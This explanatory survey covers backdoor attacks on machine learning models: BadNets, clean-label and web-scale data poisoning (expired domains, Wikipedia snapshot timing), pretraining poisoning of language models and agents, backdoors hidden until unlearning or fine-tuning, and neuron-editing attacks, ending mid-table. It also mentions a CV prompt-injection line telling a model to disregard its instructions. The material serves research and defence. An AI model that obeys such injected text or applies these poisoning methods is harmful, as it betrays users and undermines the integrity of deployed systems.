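# Backdoor attacks on machine learning models and how they defeat security systems

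## What a backdoor in a machine learning model is

A backdoor in a machine learning model, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and that stays dormant until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. For example, a camera system that draws a box around each person in a video feed might box everyone in a crowded canteen except one person in plain view, who is wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it. The same shirt in black does not have this effect. The camera works and the computer has no virus, so the fault is in the model. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) built a system of this kind in *Dangerous Cloak*, using a shirt that they bought online for about $3.50.

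A model is a function, f, that turns an input x, such as a photograph, into an answer f(x). The answer may be a category such as "stop sign" or, for an object detector (the kind of model in the canteen), a list of labelled boxes. The model computes its answer through a long series of multiplications and additions involving the input and the model's weights, which are often millions of numbers. A training program sets the weights using training data, a large collection of examples that each carry a label, the answer somebody has marked as correct. The program repeatedly compares the model's answers with the labels, expresses the mismatch as a single number, and adjusts the weights a little to reduce that number. The developers then try the finished model on a test set (or validation set) of labelled examples kept out of training, and count how many it gets right.

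They rely on that count because the weights are nearly unreadable. A developer who opens the file sees only tables of numbers, with no written instruction such as "ignore the blue shirt".

### Definition and measurement

Write y for the correct answer to x, t for the answer the attacker wants, and T for the operation that adds the trigger to an input, such as putting the shirt on the person or a sticker on the road sign. A model has a backdoor if an attacker has arranged for both of these to hold:

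- f(x) = y on a clean input
- f(T(x)) = t on the same input with the trigger added

In the canteen example, the target output t is the correct list of boxes with one box missing. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that first proposed the attack, also includes an untargeted version, in which the attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer on a triggered input.

No real model satisfies either equation for every input, so researchers measure how often each one holds. Clean accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the probability that f(T(x)) = t. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) counts only inputs whose correct answer is not t, because a model that would have answered t anyway is not evidence that the trigger works. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*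 (2026) formalises the attacker's aim as a high success rate with a loss of clean accuracy too small for the model's users to notice. For object detectors, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), the success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the intended misbehaviour occurs, such as failing to detect a person.

A hypothetical example shows why ordinary testing misses backdoors. A company buys a model that classifies each face at the door as "employee" or "stranger". The seller has planted a backdoor that makes the model classify anyone wearing a yellow badge with a black star as an employee. The company tests the model on photographs of 500 employees and 500 strangers, but none of them wears the badge, so the test never triggers the backdoor.

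| | Honest model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the test set | 970 of 1,000 | 970 of 1,000 |
| Clean accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| Strangers let in once the badge is added | 15 of 500 | 490 of 500 |
| Attack success rate | 3% | 98% |

The company can fill in the first two rows. To fill in the others it would have to put the badge on the strangers, and only the seller has any reason to think of the badge. Gu and colleagues model the purchase in much this way: the user sets a target accuracy and accepts any model that reaches it on held-out data, and the attacker succeeds without ever seeing those data. (The honest model's 3% belongs in the table too. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) runs a clean model on the same triggered samples, so that ordinary mistakes do not count as the backdoor's work. Here the backdoor accounts for 95 of the 98 points.)

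A few stray badges in the test set probably would not reveal the backdoor. If one photograph in 10,000 happens to show the badge, the backdoor can lower measured accuracy by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. Chance alone moves a score of 97% on 1,000 photographs by about half a point in either direction, since the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000), or roughly 0.0054. A larger test set reduces this noise but does not increase the backdoor's effect on accuracy. A tester who guessed that the badge was the trigger could expose the backdoor with ten photographs, but guessing is difficult because the trigger could be almost any object, colour, sound or phrase.

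### Planting and triggering

A backdoor attack happens in two stages, which can be months apart. First, usually during training, the attacker plants the backdoor. Later, when the model is in use, somebody presents the trigger. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over data at both stages.

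To plant a backdoor, an attacker must be able to alter some of the training examples or their labels, the training code, or the model's weights. Attackers usually do this during training, but they can also do it afterward. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could turn a capable model into a "sleeper agent" by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units that the weights connect.

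Triggering a backdoor is much easier than planting one. Someone only has to show the model the trigger pattern, for example by wearing a certain shirt or typing a certain phrase, which requires no password, computation or access to the machine. The person carrying the trigger may not know they have it. Ma and colleagues imagine an attacker who chooses a company's uniform as the trigger for a self-driving car's detector, so the victims wear it to work every day.

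A backdoor attack needs both a backdoored model and an input containing the trigger, which gives people some protection. An attacker who has poisoned a dataset gains nothing if no triggered input can reach the finished model, and a trigger such as the blue shirt has no effect on a clean detector.

### Who could plant one

Data suppliers are the largest group of people who could plant a backdoor. Few developers collect all their own examples, so they buy them, accept contributions or gather them from the web. Ma and colleagues point out that auditing the annotations for object detection is tedious enough for a contributor to exploit. An outsider can also secretly become a supplier. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a method that Will Pearce presented at a security conference in 2023. Their report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence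 research programme on backdoors. Some large datasets are spread over many internet domains, and anyone who buys an expired domain can change what developers download from it.

A hired trainer has far more power. In the arrangement Gu and colleagues analyse, the user sends the trainer a description of the network and the training data, and gets back a set of weights. The trainer can add training examples, change the learning algorithm's settings or write some of the weights directly. The user can dictate the network's structure but not how the trainer produces its weights.

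The publisher of a downloadable model is in a similar position, without needing a contract. Many developers start from somebody else's model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, and a backdoor can survive that step. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as ways to hijack coding agents, which can let an attacker run code on the victim's system.

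Another kind of attacker is an insider, who already has valid credentials and knows where everything is. Reese and colleagues cite press reports about an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. Their other insider cases are mostly thefts of trade secrets, which are better evidence of insiders' access than of tampering. An intruder who breaks into a company's model storage gains much the same access. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found weaknesses in Hugging Face, a large public platform for models, that let them access other customers' private models without authorisation.

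In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were not currently being seen in the wild. Most publicly disclosed cases were academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts. When the programme ran its detection methods on models from public repositories, it found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Because those methods are imperfect, the result is fairly weak evidence that planted backdoors are rare.

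### Neighbouring attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to fool a model nobody has tampered with. It can have the same visible effect as a backdoor, such as making a detector miss a person in a printed shirt. To create an adversarial example, the attacker has to compute a pattern that exploits the model's existing weaknesses, whereas a backdoor attacker first chooses a pattern, which can be one already sold in shops, and then alters the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. They expected backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed, because the purpose of a neural network is to pick out properties of an input and treat them specially.

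Ma and colleagues added in 2022 that computed patterns, unlike backdoor triggers, lost much of their effect when the wearer moved, turned or stood further away. That contrast has since weakened. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) computed printable textures for shirts, trousers and hats that keep working through entire walking videos, in both physical and digital tests. The two attacks still differ in whether somebody tampered with the model, but an outside examiner may find that hard to establish. A patch that flips a model's answer might be evidence of either attack, so the TrojAI test teams trained their models to resist adversarial examples as far as they reasonably could. Ordinary errors also made the results harder to interpret. Models can also learn false shortcuts from data nobody has tampered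 with, such as a link between cows and grass, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. An attacker may be able to exploit these shortcuts, but they fall outside the definition used here because nobody put them there.

Some poisoning only makes a model worse. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which the attacker sent spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, until the filter began to block legitimate mail and became useless. Such damage usually shows up in the standard performance figures. Gu and colleagues discuss an attack on collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the data caused a target class to be misclassified 99% of the time. They note that a validation set would have revealed the problem, and the model would probably never have gone into use. An attacker who plants a backdoor preserves the model's accuracy on clean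 inputs so that the user will keep the model.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they take their instructions and their material as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application, and the model may obey. This attack requires no earlier tampering with the model, and the same line might work on another company's model. A backdoor trigger can also be a phrase inside a document, but it need not be an instruction and can be a meaningless string that an untampered model would ignore.

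The word "backdoor" comes from ordinary software, where it means a secret way in that somebody has written into the code, such as a second password that always works. A programmer who finds the right line can read it and delete it. Model files can also carry malicious code that runs as soon as somebody loads the file, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends conventional malware scanning against it. Such scanning does not help when the hidden behaviour is in the model's weights, because there is no malicious code to find. A password check accepts only the exact password, whereas Microsoft found that backdoors in language models often respond to partial or garbled versions of the trigger phrase, and in some models to a single token of it (a word or a piece of a word). This makes it more likely that somebody will set off the backdoor by accident, and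 it gives a defender searching for the trigger more ways to find it.

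## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

The best-studied way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with some of the training examples, so that the developer's own training program builds the backdoor into the model. An attacker who can reach only the training data of the face classifier at the company door first chooses a trigger, the yellow badge with the black star, and a target answer, "employee". The attacker then takes some photographs of strangers from the training data, pastes the badge onto each one and changes its label to "employee". The attacker puts these poisoned samples back among thousands of untouched photographs, and the developer trains the model as usual.

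The training program works as usual, adjusting the weights until the model's answers fit the labels. The poisoned labels are false, but they follow the simple rule that a face with the badge is an employee.

### Why one model can learn both tasks

Write ε for the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, and θ for the model's weights. The training loss, which is the number the program tries to reduce, then has two parts:

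L(θ) = (1 − ε) × L_clean(θ) + ε × L_poison(θ)

L_clean is the average mismatch between answers and labels on the clean examples, and L_poison is the same average on the poisoned samples.

The two parts hardly ever call for different answers to the same input, because every poisoned sample contains the trigger and almost no clean example does. A model can therefore bring both parts close to zero by answering "employee" when there is a badge and answering normally when there isn't. Gu and colleagues picture this as a normal network running beside a small trigger detector, with a final layer that overrides the normal answer when the detector finds the trigger. An attacker could not deliver that design, because the user has specified the network's structure and would notice the extra components. But their experiments showed that training on poisoned data can encode the same behaviour in the weights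 of an ordinary network.

A toy example shows how. Suppose a classifier computes a score for the target class and converts it into a probability:

score = u + v × b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here u is the input's usual score, b is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and v is the weight the model gives the trigger. Before the model trains on any poisoned data, v is 0, so a stranger's face with u = −4 has a 1.8% probability of being classed as an employee, with or without the badge. If training raises v to 8, the same face with the badge scores −4 + 8 = 4, and the probability rises to 98.2%. Without the badge, b is 0, so v has no effect and the probability is still 1.8%.

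The loss on a poisoned sample is −ln p, and the program lowers it by raising v. Each update raises v in proportion to 1 − p, which falls from 0.982 at the start to 0.018 by the time v reaches 8. Clean photographs don't change v, because their b is zero, so no number of them will correct the model's reliance on the badge.

Real networks have no separate weight for the trigger. They use the same weights for clean and triggered inputs, so the separation is less neat. But Gu and colleagues found something close to v in the last feature-extracting layer of a traffic sign model. Three groups of neurons there were active only when the trigger was in the picture, and the trigger did not affect the other neurons.

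The damage to clean accuracy also shrinks quickly as the poisoning rate falls. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that if the loss is smooth around its clean minimum, a poisoning rate of ε moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε. Because the loss is nearly flat at that minimum, the clean loss rises only in proportion to ε², so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. In the language models they trained on corrupted text, damage instead grew as a non-integer power of ε, which they tentatively attribute to rare examples that carry a lot of information. Their theory for that case gives exponents below 2, so the damage probably shrinks more slowly than the square of ε. They studied general corruption, at higher rates than a backdoor attacker would use, and did not measure any backdoor.

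Poisoning can only plant a trigger that the model is able to learn from examples. An attacker might want a trigger that works like a digital signature, which the attacker can produce at will and nobody else can work out. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning cannot keep such a trigger secret from a defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used. If the rule behind the trigger is too hard to learn, training installs no backdoor, and if it is learnable, the defender can recover it by rerunning the training. In Kaneko's tests on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (weights), the attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard. The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of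 the trigger, which are usually the difficult part to get. The proof also does not apply to attackers who write the weights directly.

### BadNets: digits and stop signs

Gu and colleagues first posted BadNets in August 2017 and published a longer version in 2019. Their simplest experiment used a network that classified handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the ordinary images. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another with the single pixel. The error rate on clean digits stayed between 0.45% and 0.67%, about the same as the 0.5% of a network trained without poison, and even the least successful attack made the network misread 99.91% of triggered digits as the target digit. They also compared training sets with 10%, 33% and 50% poisoned images, and 10% was enough for the attack to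 work.

The second experiment used a detector for US traffic signs, trained on 8,612 images. The attackers pasted a picture of a sticker, roughly the size of a Post-it note, onto signs in the training images and relabelled the stop signs as speed limit signs. They made three versions, with a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The models classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stickered stop signs, respectively, as speed limit signs.

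Gu and colleagues put the loss of accuracy on clean images at less than 1%. That holds for the yellow square trigger (89.3% on average, against 90.0% for the model without a backdoor) and for the flower trigger, which gave slightly higher accuracy than the model without a backdoor. But the bomb trigger lowered accuracy by almost three points, and accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each type of sign separately might well have noticed. The team also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This was the first physical demonstration of such an attack on traffic signs, though it used only one sign.

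The next experiment tested whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning for another country. A hypothetical user downloads the US model, keeps the layers that extract visual features, and retrains the final layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The resulting model classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A model without the backdoor, retrained the same way, dropped from 72.7% to 70.2% when the trigger appeared, so the sticker itself probably accounts for two or three of the 13 points. The rest comes from the backdoor, which survived because the neurons that respond to the trigger were in the layers the user kept. It was weakened, though, since the retrained model still classified most triggered signs correctly.

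An attacker can strengthen the surviving effect by amplifying those neurons before publishing the model. Amplifying them by a factor of 10 reduced accuracy to 49.7% on Swedish signs with the trigger and 71.3% on clean signs. A factor of 100 reduced accuracy to 30.8% and 59.4%, but a user would be much more likely to reject a model that had lost so much accuracy on clean signs.

### Making the poison harder to see

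Somebody looking through the BadNets training images could spot the attack, because a stop sign with a yellow square on it is labeled "speed limit". Later attackers tried to eliminate both giveaways, the visible patch and the wrong label.

An attacker can hide the patch by blending a faint pattern into the whole image. If x is the photograph and q the pattern, the poisoned image is (1 − α)x + αq, and a small α leaves the photograph looking almost untouched. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, kept a corner pattern but slightly changed the brightness of the existing pixels instead of painting over them. They point out that the attacker can use the faint pattern in training, when somebody might inspect the images, and a bolder one later if nobody is checking the input. Other changes to an image can also serve as triggers. Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025),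 in *Unconstrained Concealed Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks using Machine Unlearning*, tested a checkerboard patch alongside triggers that slightly warp the picture, reduce its range of colours or alter its frequency components.

The wrong label is the more serious giveaway. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, many of them plainly mislabelled, so a person checking those 300 would have caught the attack.

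Clean-label poisoning avoids this by leaving every label correct. Simply adding the trigger to pictures that already belong to the target class, such as birds labelled "bird", mostly fails. Even at 25% poisoning, Tsipras and colleagues got more than 50% attack success for only one class. The toy example shows why. A clear picture of a bird might have u = 4, which gives "bird" a probability of 98.2% before the trigger has any effect. The push on v is then 0.018, about 55 times weaker than the push from a mislabelled picture, so the model learns little about the trigger from it.

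Their solution was to make the birds harder to recognise. If the attacker degrades a picture until u is 0, the push on v rises to 0.5, and the trigger becomes useful again as a clue to the label. One method used an image generator to move the picture part of the way towards another class. The other added a small adversarial perturbation, computed on a separate model, that made the picture as misleading as possible within a fixed limit. Both produced working backdoors from pictures that a person would still label as birds. The attacker has to do more computation than in BadNets and needs a model or data reasonably close to the victim's.

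*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that falsifies training labels but leaves the images unchanged. The trigger must therefore be a property that the mislabeled images already share. Once the model is in use, the attacker activates the backdoor by finding an input with that property or slightly altering one to add it.

Attackers also have to stop the backdoor from firing too often. Suppose the trigger is the blue shirt with the cartoon bear, and training has split v = 8 evenly between "blue shirt" and "bear". A black shirt with the bear then raises the usual score from −4 to 0, which is a probability of 50%, so half the people in black bear shirts would set off the backdoor. Attackers prevent this with cover samples, which are training examples that resemble the trigger but keep their correct labels, such as black shirts with bears and plain blue shirts. To fit both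 the cover samples and the poisoned samples, a model has to respond to the combination of blue and bear.

### How much poison is needed

Researchers who work on images usually state the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training set. Gu and colleagues used 10% for digits, and Alam and colleagues used from 1% for the checkerboard patch to 10% for the warped images. Attacks on the largest language models would be impractical if they required similar shares, because even 0.1% of the training text can be hundreds of millions of tokens.

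In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest of these trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, got either half or double that ratio. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens.

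The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Anthropic explains that the team chose this behaviour because it is easy to measure right after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text. More harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, usually need further training before they can be measured reliably. The team scored the output by perplexity, which is higher when the tokens are less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded.

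With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The results with 250 documents were similar for the 600-million-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models, even though those documents made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the larger model's.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data poisoned to make it switch from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples. They also fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

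The toy example suggests why the number of poisoned samples could matter more than their share of the data. During one pass through the data, each poisoned sample pushes v upwards and each clean example leaves it unchanged, so the total push depends on the number of poisoned samples. Extra clean data makes training longer but doesn't reverse the push. Souly and colleagues similarly hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data. When they put more poisoned samples in each update, the attack needed more of them overall. In a real network, though, clean data can have some effect. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone.

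The study did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. It also tested no models larger than 13 billion parameters, and its pretraining experiments covered only two simple behaviours.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that makes an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) issue hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% attack success, even where 750 examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples therefore mattered more than their share of the data here too, but the number needed was several times larger than 250. The clean data kept the backdoor conditional on its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model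 misbehaved too openly.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines poisoning for another purpose, to extract private data that a model learned in fine-tuning. With 100 poisoned samples, the attack worked about as well when the fine-tuning set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. The rate of near-verbatim extraction stayed at 6.5–7.5% in one setting and 6.0–6.3% in another.

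The hardest test so far is whether poison in pretraining can control what a finished agent does. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then put each model through clean post-training, the later stages that turned it into an agent able to run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. It survived, and was much stronger in the larger models:

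| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary-looking file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

These figures somewhat overstate how reliably the attack works, because a test request counted as a success if the agent ran the command in any of 32 attempts. But the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

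This experiment used far more poisoned documents than the 2025 study, about 500,000 at a rate of 0.1%. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, still ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the backdoor's success rate after post-training fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in a single run with the rare string. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this kind of behaviour. But 250 documents should not be taken as a general threshold, because the amount needed clearly depends on what the backdoor has to do and how much clean training it has to survive.

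### How poison gets into a data set

Outsourced labelling gives an attacker the easiest access to training data. A contractor who sorts photographs into categories can't change the photographs but can change their labels, and a clean-image attack requires only that. A dishonest contributor could also tamper with the bounding boxes in an object detector's training data or the files used to train a malware classifier.

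People with no connection to the developer can tamper with training data taken from the web. In the main study of this route, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten large image data sets that consist of web addresses and captions. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from those addresses, sometimes years after the list was published, when some of the domains may have new owners.

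"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" found that $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each data set it studied. Older data sets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. In a face data set from 2010, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.71% in the 400-million-image LAION-400M from 2021. Even a data set released during the study was vulnerable on its first day, because some domains had expired during the nearly year-long collection. To check whether people still downloaded these data sets, the researchers bought some of the domains and logged the requests. In six months, they counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

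Researchers tested the effect by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and training a model on it. The model misclassified a picture they had chosen in advance in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to get a harmless picture flagged as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time. These attacks targeted particular pictures and used no trigger, so they show that very little poisoned web data can change a large model, but they do not demonstrate a backdoor.

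Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on data sets built from Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site. These snapshots copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time a malicious edit to appear just before an article was copied. The edit would stay in the snapshot even after an editor reversed it on the site.

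The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out the domain attack. In one data set they checked, a single domain had new pictures as well as a new owner, who was only showing advertisements. The researchers proposed publishing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the file) for each image so that downloaders can reject altered ones. Six of the ten data sets have since done this. Three later data sets still came out without hashes, possibly because checking hashes also means rejecting images that their owners have only resized or compressed.

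More recently, researchers have asked how much planted text would survive the cleaning that developers apply to web data. (Filters designed specifically to find poison are a separate matter.) Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who posts comments on public web pages. They estimated the chance of success in three steps, using real crawled pages but inserting the poison only in their own copies:

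- 3.4% of pages had a comment section
- 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text
- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to post spam on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated tools could do. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements because their text does not appear in the crawled pages. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. This rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

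Graf and colleagues then trained models on text with such comments mixed in, written to favour one company over a competitor. The models picked up the bias, but fine-tuning on clean data removed more of it from larger models, leaving about 40% of the effect at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with larger models more susceptible after post-training. The two results may be compatible. The bias had no trigger, so it could affect any conversation in the fine-tuning data, where training could correct it. A backdoor activates only when its trigger appears, which doesn't happen in clean data. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly, and neither study used models larger than 4 billion parameters.

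### Backdoors that stay weak until after deployment

A concealed backdoor hardly works when the developer tests the model, even with the right trigger. It becomes effective later, after someone changes the model.

For every poisoned image, Alam and colleagues added five cover samples, which were copies of triggered images with very faint random noise and the correct label. Because these were almost identical to the poisoned images, they nearly cancelled the backdoor instead of only sharpening it. Across four data sets and four kinds of trigger, the attack success rate fell from 90–100% to 3–19%. On one standard set of small photographs, the patch trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 17.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 83%.

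The attacker then asks the developer to delete the cover samples. Privacy laws in some places give people the right to have their data removed, and developers can respond with machine unlearning, which adjusts a model to behave as if it had never trained on that data. Once the cover samples' influence is gone, nothing counteracts the poisoned samples, and the attack's success rate rises again. The attacker never needs access to the model, but the developer must accept contributions from the public and honour deletion requests by changing the deployed model.

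Other concealed backdoors activate when the user fine-tunes the model. The attacker in this case publishes the model and controls its whole training process as well as the data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 method called FAB. The attacker simulates a user's fine-tuning during training and looks for weights that make the model behave normally until it is fine-tuned, then misbehave. In tests, ordinary fine-tuning switched on behaviours such as inserting advertisements or refusing reasonable requests, even though the attacker did not know what data the user would choose. The method worked much less well when the user's task conflicted with the hidden behaviour.

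*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies a similar idea to image models. The attacker first trains the model on the normal task and the backdoor together, then suppresses the backdoor before release. The user's fine-tuning brings it back. The attack is designed for users who retrain the whole network, whereas some earlier attacks of this kind assumed that the user would leave part of it frozen, as in the Swedish experiment.

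## Backdoors that need no poisoned data

FAB and Poison-then-Hide rely on both bad examples and the attacker's control over how the training program uses them. That control lets the attacker plant backdoors that someone who only supplies data cannot. An attacker who can modify the finished model or design its structure may not need training examples at all.

### Controlling the training

A data supplier can influence the loss only by adding or altering examples, and the developer's program usually gives each example the same weight. Someone who runs the training can rewrite the loss function, for example as

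L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + β × L_poison(θ) + λ × L_hide(θ)

The factor β lets an attacker strengthen the backdoor's influence without adding more poison. If one photograph in 100,000 carries the trigger, multiplying its loss by 1,000 gives it about as much influence as a poisoning rate of 1%. The program can also create the triggered photographs while it runs, so an auditor who inspects the stored training data would find only clean examples.

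The last term, L_hide, penalises whatever might reveal the backdoor, which is hard to do through examples alone. Suppose the trigger in the toy classifier covers 64 pixels and an examiner will look for unusually large weights. A backdoor that puts a weight of v = 8 on a single pixel stands out. A weight of 0.125 on each of the 64 pixels gives the same total score and is harder to spot. If L_hide is the sum of the squared trigger weights, it is 64 for the first version and 1 for the second, so training favours the second.

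FAB also changes the loss, to reward weights that misbehave only after the user's fine-tuning. Attacks on some object detectors need a changed loss too (see the section on person detectors). Attackers can also replace the usual training method. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent attacks on tool-using agents, Sleeper Cell and Kerkoporta. Both combine ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own outputs instead of showing it the right answer.

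### Editing a finished model

An attacker who runs the whole training needs money and a user willing to accept the resulting model. Editing a model that somebody else has already trained is much cheaper. Reese and colleagues trace this approach to ROME, a method for changing single facts in a language model by rewriting a few of its weights. BadEdit, a 2024 attack, used the same idea to make a rare word trigger an output chosen by the attacker. It needed 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts to calculate the edit, and its success rate was often near 100% on models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters.

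Microsoft's Lazarus, the method that Zeng and colleagues published in November 2026, edits fewer than ten neurons. It exploits the fact that many neurons in a large language model are dormant, meaning that they contribute almost nothing on ordinary text. In the layer that Lazarus edits, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, multiplied by an activation

a = silu(g) × u, where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

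Here g and u are two scores that the neuron computes from the text so far. The value of silu(g) is about −0.0005 at g = −10, so the neuron is practically off, and almost 10 at g = 10. An attacker can therefore rewrite a dormant neuron so that g stays strongly negative on normal text and turns positive when the trigger appears. The neuron's vector then pushes the model towards one token. Each edited neuron supplies about one token of the output, so a short command takes only a handful of edited neurons.

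Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work. When they fitted the edit to 23 recorded sessions, the model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions. With 2,405 sessions, the rate was 99.7%. The command never appeared in the harmless sessions they tested. The attack was less successful on Qwen3.6-27B, at 51.0% with 23 sessions and 83.7% with 2,393, although they call that model "equally vulnerable". The attacker also has to guess what software will surround the model, because each agent program expects commands in its own format. In a format not used to fit the edit, the agent produced exactly the intended action 40% of the time.

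Claude Code, an AI agent running Opus 4.5, found the core idea in February 2026. The researchers then spent months turning it into a method. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) distinguishes this from a harder task, in which a general-purpose language model writes the edit from plain instructions, without seeing examples or running the target model.

Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, also had AI agents do the editing, but let them run the target model. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to edit five vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and answer in text. Three of the models screen images for unsafe content, and the attacker wants them to answer "safe". The other two answer questions about the text in a picture, and the attacker wants them to answer "1337". The agents worked offline, could not use gradients or training loops,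 and designed the trigger together with the edit. The trigger could change each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels, which people generally can't see.

| Model | Agent | Weights changed | Cost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (screening) | Opus 5.5 | 23,757 (0.003%) | $23 | 93–98% |
| QwenGuard (screening) | Opus 5.5 | 712,463 (0.019%) | $15 | at least 98% |
| QwenGuard (screening) | Mythos 5.2 | 859,668 (0.023%) | $19 | at least 98% |
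| ShieldGemma 2 (screening) | Opus 5.5 | 632,831 (0.015%) | $10 | at least 98% |
| ShieldGemma 2 (screening) | Mythos 5.2 | 13,829 (0.0003%) | $29 | at least 98% |
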